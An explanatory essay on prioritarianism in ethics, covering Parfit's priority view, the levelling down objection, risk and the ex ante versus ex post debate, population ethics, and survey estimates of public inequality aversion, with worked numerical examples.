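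The priority view doesn't determine how much more benefits to the worse off matter, and Parfit thought we have to use our judgement. In the power family, the city ranks higher than the suburb only if γ is above about 1.9. The suburb ranks higher under both the square root and the logarithm.

Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, describes a more lopsided case. Dolores has been mentally ill since adolescence and homeless on and off, and her lifetime wellbeing is 800. Felicity is rich, creative and happy in her family, and her lifetime wellbeing is 10,000. You can give one of them a bowl of gelato. Felicity would gain three units and Dolores only one, because sweet things hurt her teeth and she would drop most of it. Arneson would give it to Dolores, and so would any rule in the power family with γ above about 0.43. Someone could therefore agree with him about the gelato and still choose to move to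 the suburb.

Arneson points out that other views also favour Dolores. An egalitarian would help Dolores because this narrows the gap between the two women, and a sufficientarian would help her because only she lacks enough. A utilitarian who gives extra weight to relieving suffering may agree about some similar cases. Changing the example separates some of these views. If both women had enough, the sufficientarian would no longer favour Dolores. If we could either save Felicity from a broken leg or give Dolores a wonderful holiday, this utilitarian would lean towards Felicity, while a prioritarian would still lean towards Dolores. Separating priority from equality is harder, and Parfit spent most of his lecture on it.

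### Absolute levels and levelling down

Parfit compares being badly off to being high on a mountain. People at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian cares about how badly off people are in absolute terms, not how they compare with others.

He also imagines a divided world, with two groups of equal size separated by an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either one group is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Someone might prefer the equal world although its average is lower. An egalitarian who prefers it has to say that inequality is bad in itself, since neither group can envy or dominate the other. A prioritarian can say that the worse-off group's gain of 40 matters more than the other group's loss of 60, which is true in the power family when γ is above about 1.2.

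The view that inequality is bad in itself faces what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be good in one way, however it comes about. Blinding everyone who can see would then be good in one way, even if it did nothing for the blind. Most egalitarians also value wellbeing, so they can say such a change would be terrible overall, but the objection is that it would not be good in any way.

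Larry Temkin accepts the implication. Parfit quotes him as saying that a world in which only some people are blind is, in one respect, worse than a world in which everyone is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Temkin also thinks the objection relies on a false principle, that one outcome can't be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait a few months and have a different child who will be happy. Waiting seems better, even though conceiving now would be worse for neither child. The first would have a life worth living, and the second would never exist.

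The philosopher Nils Holtug has two answers for prioritarians. One is that they don't need Temkin's principle. The distribution (1, 1, 5, 5) is more equal than (3, 7, 10, 15), but everyone is far worse off in it, and it seems odd for a theory of justice to imply that it is better in any respect. The other answer is to widen the principle so that it also counts what would be good for people who exist in only one of the outcomes. Waiting can then be better because the happy child, once born, benefits from existing, while levelling down still benefits nobody. This answer assumes that existing can be better for a person than never existing, which some philosophers deny.

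Parfit thought the levelling down objection had great force but was not decisive. Many people believe it would be bad if a murderer escaped punishment, even if the punishment would benefit no one. Parfit rejected that belief because of doubts about free will, not because the punishment would benefit no one. So he was reluctant to dismiss equality merely because levelling down benefits no one.

The objection also doesn't affect people who think of equality as something we owe each other rather than as a feature of good outcomes. They can hold that we should aim for equality only when this helps the worse off. Parfit worried that such a view covers too little, because it implies that nothing is wrong with the divided world, where nobody has treated anyone unjustly. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that a priority view about what we owe each other would be just as limited, so the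 objection gives no reason to prefer that priority view to the corresponding view about equality.

Some philosophers argue that prioritarianism faces the levelling-down objection too. Ingmar Persson points out that levelling down raises the average moral value of the wellbeing that remains. If we score each person by the square root of their wellbeing, two people at 4 and 16 have a total score of 6 for 20 units, or 0.3 per unit. If the better-off person falls to 4, the total is 4 for 8 units, or 0.5 per unit. Weber answers that this average is as irrelevant as the population's average height, because prioritarians value the total score, which has fallen.

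Weber also shows that a careless version of the view can recommend levelling down. Suppose we weight each person's whole gain or loss by 1 divided by the square of their starting level, and three people have wellbeing levels of 10, 5 and 5.

1. Move to (5, 4, 15). The losses count for 5/100 and 1/25, a total of 0.09. The third person's gain counts for 10/25, or 0.4, so this is an improvement.
2. Move to (5, 5, 5). The second person's gain counts for 1/16, or about 0.063, and the third person's loss for 10/225, or about 0.044, so this is an improvement too.

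Together, these steps lower the first person from 10 to 5 and help nobody. The mistake is to give the third person's last unit of wellbeing, from 14 to 15, the same weight as their first, from 5 to 6. Under the formula that adds up g(w), a unit gets less weight the better off the person is, and with γ = 2 both steps make things worse.

### What the arguments for priority assume

Parfit distinguishes the size of a benefit from its moral importance. Utilitarians say that resources do less good as people get more of them. He adds that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". The utilitarian claim has exceptions, such as people whose disabilities prevent them from benefiting much from money, but the moral claim is supposed to have none. His argument depends on the assumption that we can measure benefits before deciding how much they matter, and on intuitions about cases such as Nagel's.

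According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Adler holds that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and that when only two people are affected, the better outcome is the one favoured by the stronger claim. Suppose that a policy would lower Iris from 10 to 9 and raise Juan from 4 to 5. They have the same amount at stake, so if a person's level has any influence on the strength of their claim, Juan's must be stronger, which gives us the Pigou–Dalton principle. A utilitarian will deny that levels have any influence and so consider the two claims equally strong. Adler's framework supports separability more strongly, since it is hard to see why the strength of Juan's claim should depend on someone the policy doesn't affect.

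Holtug's account assigns value to the combination of a person's gain and that person's level of wellbeing. The value is greater if the gain is larger or the level is lower. This explains why a prioritarian sees nothing good in levelling down, in which no one gains. But the account assumes that equal gains matter more at lower levels, which utilitarians reject, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

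None of these arguments establishes continuity. Prioritarians usually defend it by pointing to the extreme results of rules that lack it, such as leximin. But the encyclopedia notes that a rule can lack continuity without being extreme. An example is a rule that ranks outcomes by one priority rule and breaks any ties with a second priority rule that uses a different g.

Utilitarians have a direct rival to Pigou–Dalton, which states that a change affecting only two people, one who gains and one who loses, is an improvement if the gain is larger than the loss and neutral if they are equal. The sum rule is the only welfarist ranking that satisfies this principle. In Nagel's family example, it favors the move to the suburb. People who find that answer obviously right have little reason to accept the arguments for priority, which those who already reject it may not need. Michael Otsuka and Alex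 Voorhoeve raise a further objection to priority, about choices that involve risk.

### Is priority just utilitarianism on another scale?

John Broome doubts that prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all, because any priority rule becomes the sum rule if we use g(w) instead of w as the measure of a person's wellbeing.

Nagel's children show what this relabelling involves. With γ = 2, we can use g(w) = −100/w.

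| | Original scale | Gain | New scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child, if the family chooses the suburb | 20 → 25 | 5 | −5 → −4 | 1 |
| Disabled child, if the family chooses the city | 9 → 10 | 1 | −11.1 → −10 | 1.1 |

On the new scale, the disabled child has slightly more to gain, so a utilitarian also chooses the city. But Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more. The two scales differ on which child would gain more, so at most one of them can be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore replies that we must first find a plausible measure of wellbeing, without adjusting it to fit our moral ranking, and only then ask whether to add the numbers up as they are or transform them first. Arneson similarly keeps morality out of the measure of wellbeing. In his view, being a hero doesn't in itself make anyone better off, nor does being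 a scoundrel in itself make anyone worse off.

This reply works if we can compare the sizes of benefits without relying on moral judgements or attitudes to risk. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, still doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. If he is right that we have no clear idea of amounts of benefit in this sense, Nagel's stipulation has no clear meaning either, and it is hard to say what a prioritarian and a utilitarian disagree about.

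### The egalitarian twin

Prioritarianism is also hard to distinguish from some forms of egalitarianism. Any continuous welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton is equivalent to one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total wellbeing. As the economist Marc Fleurbaey has discussed, every prioritarian ranking is therefore equivalent to an egalitarian one.

For a priority rule, we can find the penalty by subtracting the equally distributed equivalent from the mean and multiplying by the number of people. Using square roots and two of the policies from the first section:

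| Policy | Total | Penalty for inequality | Total minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) | 24 | 3.01 | 20.99 |
| P2 (2, 4, 8, 9) | 23 | 1.64 | 21.36 |

A prioritarian prefers P2 because the first person's gain counts for more than the losses of people who are better off. An egalitarian who uses this penalty prefers P2 because the reduction in inequality is worth more than one unit of wellbeing. They agree about every choice that leaves the population fixed, and both oppose levelling down. They disagree only about whether levelling down is good in any respect.

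The philosopher Campbell Brown thinks even this disagreement is illusory. He counts one outcome as better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were the two to differ only in that respect. Prioritarians rank (5, 5) above (2, 8), although the totals are equal, so Brown concludes that they too must call a levelled-down outcome better with respect to equality. Weber replies that prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake.

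*The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* argues that a measure is sensitive to inequality if and only if it is more sensitive to changes in the wellbeing of the worse off. Broome disagrees because he classes a view as egalitarian only if its value function isn't a sum with a separate term for each person. He describes two alternatives that every prioritarian must rank equally, while every egalitarian in his sense must prefer one of them. Once a government has chosen a formula for a fixed population, the reasons supporting it make no practical difference.

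### Many small gains

As the case of Jones and the football viewers showed, no priority rule can guarantee help to a badly off person if enough other people would each gain a little.

The same person can also lose out repeatedly. Suppose we keep facing a choice between raising one person from 10 to 50 and giving 0.1 to each of 10,000 people at 80. Under a rule with γ = 2, we would help the 10,000 about 318 times in a row. By then they would be at nearly 112, where their gains count for little enough that we would help the person at 10 instead.

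People who benefit little from help can lose out even to a single other person. With γ = 1, a unit of wellbeing for Dolores counts 12.5 times as much as a unit for Felicity. If the gelato would give Dolores one unit and Felicity 13, the rule gives it to Felicity.

Parfit accepted from the start that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off. A prioritarian can reasonably reply that avoiding leximin requires accepting some neglect of this kind. But this reply doesn't settle how large γ should be, which matters a great deal to the person at 10.

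### Populations of different sizes

So far we have assumed that the same people exist in every outcome. If we also use a priority rule to compare populations of different sizes, it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh ten billion very happy ones. The sum rule implies this too.

Adding a constant to g makes no difference when the population is fixed, but it matters a great deal when the population's size varies. In the power family, g is negative at every level when γ is above 1, so adding anyone, however happy, makes the outcome worse. Choosing a function that is zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living avoids this. One example is g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), which is also defined at negative levels.

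| Comparison | Sum rule | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| People at 1 needed to be better than ten billion at 100 | over 1,000 billion | over 635 billion |
| People at −1 needed to be worse than ten billion at −100 | over 1,000 billion | over 1,710 billion |

In the first row, the priority rule can rank the huge population higher even when its total wellbeing is more than a third lower, which Holtug calls the Super-repugnant Conclusion. This happens because most of the huge population's wellbeing falls at low levels, where each unit counts for more. The second row is more favourable to priority. Both rules imply that a large enough population with slightly bad lives is worse than ten billion people in misery, but under the priority rule that population has to be larger.

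The priority rule also partly supports the common belief that avoiding the creation of miserable people is more important than creating happy ones. With this function, adding a person with wellbeing of 100 raises the score by 0.63, while adding a person with wellbeing of −100 lowers it by 1.72. Under the sum rule, the two additions change the score by equal and opposite amounts.

Prioritarians can borrow most of the repairs that utilitarians have proposed. Averaging g over the population avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but brings back the ancient Egyptians. With a critical level l above zero, the score becomes

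the sum of g(wᵢ) − g(l) over everyone who exists.

With l = 10, each person at 1 now lowers the score by 0.085, so no number of them can be better than ten billion happy people. But adding two people at 1 lowers the score by 0.17, while adding one person at −1 lowers it by only 0.11. The rule therefore ranks creating one person whose life is worth not living above creating two people whose lives are worth living.

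We could also restrict whose wellbeing counts, for example to people who exist in every outcome under comparison. A couple's decision to have a child would then depend only on its effects on other people, even if the child's life would be full of suffering.

Parfit suggested "quarantining" comparisons between populations of different sizes, so that the problems they raise would not count against principles for a fixed population. In 2012 he went further, saying that the Priority View doesn't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes. This restriction protects the view from the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also means the view gives no guidance about the woman who could wait a few months and have a happier child.

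## Priority when outcomes are uncertain

A priority rule ranks outcomes, but a government usually has to choose a policy before it knows the outcome. It may have to decide whether to approve a drug that could harm some patients, or pay for a barrier against a flood that may never come. Agreeing on which outcomes are better doesn't settle which risks are worth taking, so a prioritarian also needs a rule for ranking prospects.

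The sum rule gives the same answer whether we add up everyone's expected wellbeing or find the total in each possible state of the world and then take the expected total. With a priority rule, it matters whether we apply g before or after averaging over the states.

Holtug tries to avoid the choice by arguing that an act's actual outcome makes it right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who hold this view still need a procedure for making decisions, and that they recommend whichever one best promotes good outcomes. They therefore have to decide how that procedure should treat risk.

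### Three versions of the rule

Write E for the expected value over the possible states.

- The *ex post* version scores each possible outcome by the usual sum and takes the expected score: E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)].
- The *ex ante* version applies g to each person's expected wellbeing and adds up the results: g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ]).
- The *expected equivalent* version finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome and takes the expected value of these levels.

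The next table applies them to two people, Carlie and Dave, with g as the square root function. A fair coin determines which state occurs, and each pair gives Carlie's level and then Dave's.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fortunes | (80, 20) | (20, 80) | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| Shared fortunes | (80, 80) | (20, 20) | 13.42 | 14.14 | 50 |
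| Carlie favoured | (80, 20) | (80, 20) | 13.42 | 13.42 | 45 |
| Sure 50 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 50 |
| Sure 46 | (46, 46) | (46, 46) | 13.56 | 13.56 | 46 |

The ex ante version ranks opposite fortunes above simply favouring Carlie, because opposite fortunes give Dave an equal chance of doing well. This matches Diamond's view about tossing a coin for the medicine. The other two versions rank these options equally. The expected equivalent version ranks shared fortunes above opposite fortunes, because shared fortunes leave Carlie and Dave equal whichever way the coin lands.

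### When expectations and outcomes disagree

Carlie and Dave each have an expected wellbeing of 50 under both policies, opposite fortunes and the sure 50. If we judge the policies by each person's expected wellbeing, they are equally good. But however the coin lands, opposite fortunes leaves one person at 80 and the other at 20, which is worse than 50 each by the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Lowering the sure level to 46 makes the conflict sharper. Each person's expected wellbeing is then 4 units lower than under opposite fortunes, so ex ante Pareto, the principle Harsanyi used, favours opposite fortunes. But with square roots the equivalent of (80, 20) is 45, so 46 each is still the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. *State dominance*, the principle that a policy is better if its outcome is better in every state, therefore favours the sure 46.

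Any strictly concave g leads to the same conflict. It puts the equivalent of (80, 20) below 50, and the conflict arises at every sure level between that equivalent and 50. Stronger priority widens this range by lowering the equivalent, which is 40 at γ = 1 and 32 at γ = 2. The two principles also conflict under leximin, rank weights and any other rule that satisfies Pigou–Dalton. The sum rule avoids the conflict because it ranks (80, 20) and (50, 50) as equally good.

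The ex ante version satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates state dominance. An agency that follows it would choose opposite fortunes over the sure 46, even though it knows that it will prefer the sure 46 whichever way the coin lands. The ex post and expected equivalent versions satisfy state dominance but can recommend a policy that lowers everyone's expected wellbeing.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues that this second result is less troubling than it sounds. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them a slightly higher expected level, 50.5 instead of 50. But a policy that is worse for everyone in expectation can still be certain to benefit the person who is worse off, as helping the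 man at 10 is here. It is hard to see why not knowing his name should change what we ought to do.

This is a good reason to prefer state dominance when people's fortunes differ. Whether to prefer it is less clear when only one person's wellbeing is at stake.

### One patient with two possible futures

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the priority view treats risks to one person like conflicts between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a patient called Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment. Her doctor must treat her before anyone knows which it will be.

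| Treatment | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected wellbeing | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | **2.32** |
| B, for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | **6** | 2.29 |

The ex post version chooses A, although B gives Anandi more expected wellbeing and the choice affects nobody else. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the doctor could justify B to her even if it turned out badly, because she also had the chance of a larger gain.

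Suppose there are two patients and no uncertainty. Bernard has the severe impairment, and treatment would raise him from 2 to 4. Chimwala has the slight one, and treatment would raise her from 7 to 10. The doctor can treat only one of them. If the doctor treats Chimwala, Bernard will have had no chance of gaining. Under the ex post version, the calculation is nevertheless the same as in Anandi's case. The gain from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 in square roots and the gain from 7 to 10 adds 0.52, so treating Bernard is better for the same reason that giving Anandi treatment A is better.

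In a later chapter, Otsuka and Voorhoeve return to Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb, with an only child, Cathy, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. In the city, her wellbeing would be 60 without the disability and 39 with it, for an expected level of 49.5. In the suburb, it would be 70 or 30, for an expected level of 50. Like Broome, they measure wellbeing through judgements about risk, so these figures already include any caution that is good for Cathy. A parent who chooses the city is therefore more cautious than Cathy's interests justify.

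The ex ante version avoids the objection, since it always maximises a single person's expected wellbeing. The expected equivalent version also chooses B if Anandi is the only person in the world, but it isn't separable, so its choice can depend on people whom neither treatment affects. With one such person at level 49, it still chooses B, but with that person at 64, it chooses A. In a large population, it almost always makes the same choice about a single patient as the ex post version, so it offers Anandi little protection in practice.

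### Can a prioritarian answer the objection?

Parfit defends giving an unconscious patient the equivalent of treatment A. If we can't ask people which risks they would accept, we should be cautious on their behalf, even if they could rationally choose to gamble. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, respect for autonomy may require the doctor to provide it.

The point about autonomy removes much of the practical awkwardness, but the case for caution is weaker. Parfit stresses that the cautious treatment has an even chance of turning out better for the patient. McCarthy points out in *The Priority View* that the other treatment has the same chance, so that chance can't show why we should give extra weight to avoiding the bad result. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's measure already reflects the ordinary reasons for caution.

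Parfit's argument from consistency is harder to answer. Otsuka agrees that we should help whichever of Tom and Ted is badly off, even though this lowers both men's expectations. Now suppose that only Tom is involved, and that he is equally likely to be at 10 or 80. His prospects are the same as before. If he could complain in the first case that we neglected him when he was badly off, Parfit asks, why couldn't he make the same complaint in the second?

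Otsuka can reply that in the first case we passed over Tom to help Ted, who had a weaker claim, while in the second we passed over Tom for a gain that he might have received himself. This difference doesn't appear in Tom's prospects, but someone who thinks that competing claims matter would not expect it to. So Parfit's argument shows what someone who holds this view must accept, but not that the view is inconsistent.

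Otsuka and Voorhoeve also set aside how Tom or Anandi compares with everyone else. Once we include the rest of the population, an egalitarian may choose treatment A too, because it would keep Anandi from falling so far behind. To separate prioritarianism from egalitarianism, Parfit imagines that either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be happy. We can either reduce the suffering in the first case or provide a slightly larger benefit in the second. Neither choice affects inequality, yet he thinks we have a stronger reason to reduce the suffering. Voorhoeve answers that relieving suffering may be especially important for reasons unrelated to priority for the worse off.

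The philosopher Andrew Williams, like Adler and Holtug, replies instead that priority applies only to conflicts between people. On this view, Anandi gets treatment B because it maximises her expected wellbeing, while Bernard still comes before Chimwala. This fits most people's reactions to the two cases, but it can produce a cycle when we compare options in pairs. This can happen if we add a second person, Ravi, and a third option, C, that gives Anandi level 9 for certain at Ravi's expense.

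| Option | Anandi | Ravi | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 7 | 9 | 5.32 |
| C | 9 | 5.3 | 5.30 |
| B | 2 or 10 | 9 | 5.29 |

Anandi's and Ravi's interests conflict between A and C, so priority applies and A is better. Their interests also conflict between C and B, and C is better. But only Anandi's interests are at stake between A and B, and B gives her the higher expectation, so B is better than A. A supporter could avoid this cycle by comparing all the available options together instead of in pairs, but whether A is better than B would then depend on whether C was available.

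Adler's account of claims also puts Bernard first without restricting the rule, because his benefit comes at a lower level of wellbeing than Chimwala's. Rendall (2013) likewise recasts the priority view in terms of competing claims. This answers the objection that the view ignores such claims, but it doesn't explain why Anandi should receive the treatment with the lower expected wellbeing.

Parfit's most ambitious reply gives priority both to people who are badly off and to people with poor prospects. Suppose Jack is 40 and ill. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another has equal chances of letting him live to 60 or 90. In a second case, Jack and Jill would both live to 70 without the gamble. With it, there is an equal chance that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the gamble may be justified in the first case and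 wrong in the second, where Jack bears the risk and Jill gets the possible gain. Parfit can agree, because the gamble raises Jack's life expectancy to 75 in the first case but lowers it to 65 in the second.

Combining the two kinds of priority doesn't remove the earlier conflict. Parfit gives no formula, but one simple combination adds the ex post and ex ante scores. For Carlie and Dave, opposite fortunes scores 27.56, a sure 49 each scores 28, and a sure 46 each scores 27.13. The combined rule ranks the sure 49 above opposite fortunes, although the sure 49 gives both people lower expectations. It also ranks opposite fortunes above the sure 46, although opposite fortunes has a worse outcome in every state. It therefore violates both ex ante Pareto and state dominance, whereas the ex post and ex ante versions each violate only one.

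### McCarthy's definition through risk

Most prioritarians start with Pigou–Dalton and treat Anandi's case as an awkward consequence. McCarthy puts such cases at the centre. Pigou–Dalton refers to units of wellbeing, whose meaning is disputed, so McCarthy's definition uses no units at all. It has three parts:

- *Anteriority*: two policies are equally good if each person faces the same prospect under both.
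- *Two-stage anonymity*: exchanging people's positions in one of the possible outcomes makes no difference to how good a policy is.
- The *priority principle*: suppose a middling life is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of a better or a worse one. It is then better for everyone to have the middling life for certain than for everyone to face the gamble and win or lose together.

A utilitarian accepts anteriority and two-stage anonymity but considers the two options in the priority principle equally good. The principle therefore implies that a risk can be bad even when it is no worse for anyone and creates no inequality.

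By this definition, only the ex post version is a form of priority. The expected equivalent version violates anteriority when it ranks shared fortunes above opposite fortunes. The ex ante version violates two-stage anonymity when it ranks opposite fortunes above favouring Carlie. McCarthy, who believes he introduced the name "ex ante prioritarianism", now regards the name as a mistake, because that rule values equal prospects. If we add the axioms of expected utility and measure wellbeing by attitudes to risk, the definition leads to the ex post formula. The definition also implies that the view of Williams and of Adler and Holtug gives up the most distinctive part of priority.

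McCarthy considers whether the idea of compensation can support the priority principle, and concludes that it can't. The proposed defence is that before a gamble, the chance of winning can compensate a person for the risk of losing, but once she has lost, having had a chance to win doesn't improve her life. Perhaps, then, we should be more cautious when judging how good the possible outcomes are than when judging her prospects. McCarthy objects that saying the chance of winning compensates her only restates that the gamble is as good for her as the certain result, and doesn't explain why it is.

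McCarthy also argues that we should adopt the convention that, when only one person exists, what is better for her is better overall. As in Broome's relabelling, a utilitarian can then adopt any ranking that a prioritarian defends, and the utilitarian's version is simpler. But if we can measure benefits independently, we can reject the Bernoulli premise and hold that caution about wellbeing is good for Anandi herself. If the right degree of caution matches g exactly, treatment A is better for her as well, and the ex post version no longer conflicts with ex ante Pareto. But a prioritarian who accepts this can't also claim to be more cautious than Anandi's own interests require.

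### A vaccine with a serious risk

Suppose everyone in a city is at level 80, and either of two vaccines would normally raise people to 81 by preventing a mild illness. The first causes a severe reaction in exactly one person in a hundred, who falls to level 4, and nobody can predict who it will be. The second causes no such reactions but has a 1 per cent chance of being contaminated, which would lower everyone to 4. These risks are far higher than those of real vaccines, to keep the arithmetic simple. The ex post and ex ante scores below are averages per person and again use square roots.

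| Policy | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | **8.944** | 8.944 | 80.00 |
| First vaccine: one person in a hundred reacts | 8.930 | **8.957** | 79.74 |
| Second vaccine: 1 per cent chance of contamination | 8.930 | **8.957** | **80.23** |

Each person's expected level is 80.23 with either vaccine, so the ex ante version and the sum rule approve both. The ex post version rejects both because it gives so much weight to the fall from 80 to 4. The expected equivalent version rejects the first vaccine, which would leave one person in a hundred at 4. It approves the second, despite a 1 per cent chance that contamination would leave everyone at 4, because everyone would then be equally badly off.

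The ex ante version faces a problem if a blood test can identify the people who would react to the first vaccine. Suppose the programme works only if nobody is exempt. Without the test, the agency would go ahead. Once it has the results, one person in a hundred has an expected level of 4 and everyone else has one of 81. The ex ante score drops to 8.930 and the agency has to cancel the programme, although the vaccine would harm just as many people as before.

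## How much priority to give: surveys and government practice up to 2026

The vaccine scores used square roots, which correspond to an inequality-aversion parameter of γ = ½ in the power family. The arguments for priority do not determine γ, so economists have surveyed the public to estimate it. Some governments use a similar parameter to weight income.

### Okun's leaky bucket and Atkinson's index

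In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Taxes can discourage work and programmes cost money to run, so the poor receive less than the rich give up. Okun asked how much could leak away before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

We can interpret a value of γ by asking the same question about wellbeing. Suppose we take a small amount of wellbeing from someone at level 8, and only part of it reaches someone at level 2. In the power family, a gain at level 2 counts 4^γ times as much as an equal loss at level 8, so the transfer is worthwhile if more than 1/4^γ of the amount taken arrives.

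| γ | Weight of the person at 2 relative to the person at 8 | Largest acceptable leak | Atkinson's index for (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 87.5% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 16 | 94% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 64 | 98.4% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 0.52 |

The last column gives Atkinson's 1970 index, the proportional gap between the mean and the equally distributed equivalent. At γ = 1, the equivalent of (2, 8) is 4 and the mean is 5, so the index is 0.2. Under that rule, making the two people equal would be worth losing up to 20 per cent of total wellbeing. The acceptable leak is much larger than 20 per cent because it applies only to the first small transfer, when the two people are still far apart.

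Moving between the four policies from the first section can also involve leaks. Moving from P1 (1, 4, 9, 10) to P2 (2, 4, 8, 9) takes two units from the better off and gives one to the worst off, so half leaks away. The priority rule ranks P2 above P1 only when γ is above about 0.38. Moving from P2 to P4 (3, 4, 4, 4) takes nine units and again gives one to the worst off, a leak of 89 per cent. The rule ranks P4 above P2 only when γ is above about 2.56.

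In the power family, the only feature of two people's levels that affects the worse-off person's priority is the ratio between them. Under the *Kolm–Pollak* rule, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, it is the gap between them. This is the exponential rule mentioned earlier, which needs no zero point. With g(w) = −e^(−αw), a small gain to the worse-off person counts e^(α × gap) times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. The next table sets α at 0.231, so that both rules give a person at level 2 the same priority over a person at level 8.

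| Levels compared | Weight of the worse-off person, power family with γ = 1 | Weight of the worse-off person, Kolm–Pollak with α = 0.231 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 2 and 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 and 8 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 102 and 108 | 1.06 | 4.00 |

The Kolm–Pollak rule implies that a gap of six units matters as much between two excellent lives as between two poor ones.

### Two surveys on life satisfaction

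Most surveys of inequality aversion ask about income or health. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked about life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,068 adults, a representative sample of the UK. Respondents learned that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units. They then rated each higher step from 0 to 100. The median answers were:

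| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The power family fits these answers best at γ = 0.48, which is close to the square-root rule. With that value, the rule ranks P2 above P1 and favours giving the gelato to Dolores, but it also favours moving Nagel's family to the suburb and leaving the worst-off person in the earlier budget example without help.

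About 21 per cent of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers imply a γ of −0.10, which is close to no priority. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, the estimate was 0.61. Confused respondents tended to give every step the same value, so Layard and Oparina think 0.48 may understate how much priority the public wants.

The estimate could also be biased upwards, because the survey measures priority only if each step on the scale is an equal gain in wellbeing. A strict utilitarian who thinks that going from 2 to 3 improves a life more than going from 9 to 10 would also place a higher value on the first gain. Layard and Oparina cite some evidence that people treat the steps as equal, including that repeated answers vary by similar amounts all along the scale. But this evidence concerns how people report their own satisfaction, not how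 they interpreted the scale when valuing other people's gains.

Support for giving priority to the worse off differed between groups, though not always as self-interest would predict. The estimate of γ was only 0.14 for people who rated their own lives at 10, while estimates for people at 7 or below ranged from 0.48 to 0.57. But people with household incomes above £60,000 favoured more priority than people with less than £20,000 (0.54 against 0.44). The estimate was 0.55 for adults under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 or over.

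Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead. They recruited 300 UK adults and described five imaginary people, whose lives the median respondent rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. In one set of questions, respondents acted as policymakers choosing between two policies. One gave everyone the same life, while the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. The share who lost out started at one in two and was lowered until the respondent accepted the unequal policy, to a minimum of one in a million. In another set, respondents faced the same choice about a risky medical treatment for themselves.

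Respondents were very cautious when answering as policymakers. When gambles involving death are excluded, the median respondent treated a loss as 4 times as important as an equal gain, compared with 2.2 times in the medical questions. Most respondents of every political leaning were averse to inequality. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45, but from the answers respondents gave as policymakers, Cooper and colleagues calculate an equally distributed equivalent of 6.53 or 5.69, depending on how they combine respondents' views.

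These answers imply far more priority than 0.48. Layard and Oparina calculate that, in the gamble study, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth 2 to 13 per cent as much as raising someone from 2 to 4. In their own study, it is worth more than 50 per cent as much. In the power family, the gamble figures correspond to a γ of roughly 1.8 to 3.5.

Some of this difference comes from attitudes to risk. The survey told policymakers that their choice would affect them too, so they may have been insuring themselves. People also tend to exaggerate very small probabilities, and correcting for this brings all the estimated equivalents to within 0.74 points of the mean. John Broome defines amounts of wellbeing through judgements about risk. On this definition, the wellbeing numbers already include the caution people show for themselves, and only the extra caution they show for others counts as priority.

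### Why health studies report much larger numbers

Health economists have estimated the same parameter, γ, at 5, 11 and 27. Most use a task like the one in Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*. Respondents learn that the poorest fifth of people can expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74, and then choose between two programmes. Programme A would add seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. Programme B would add three for the richest and, at first, eight for the poorest. Later questions reduce B's benefit to the poorest one year at a time, and the point where a respondent switches to A determines that person's γ.

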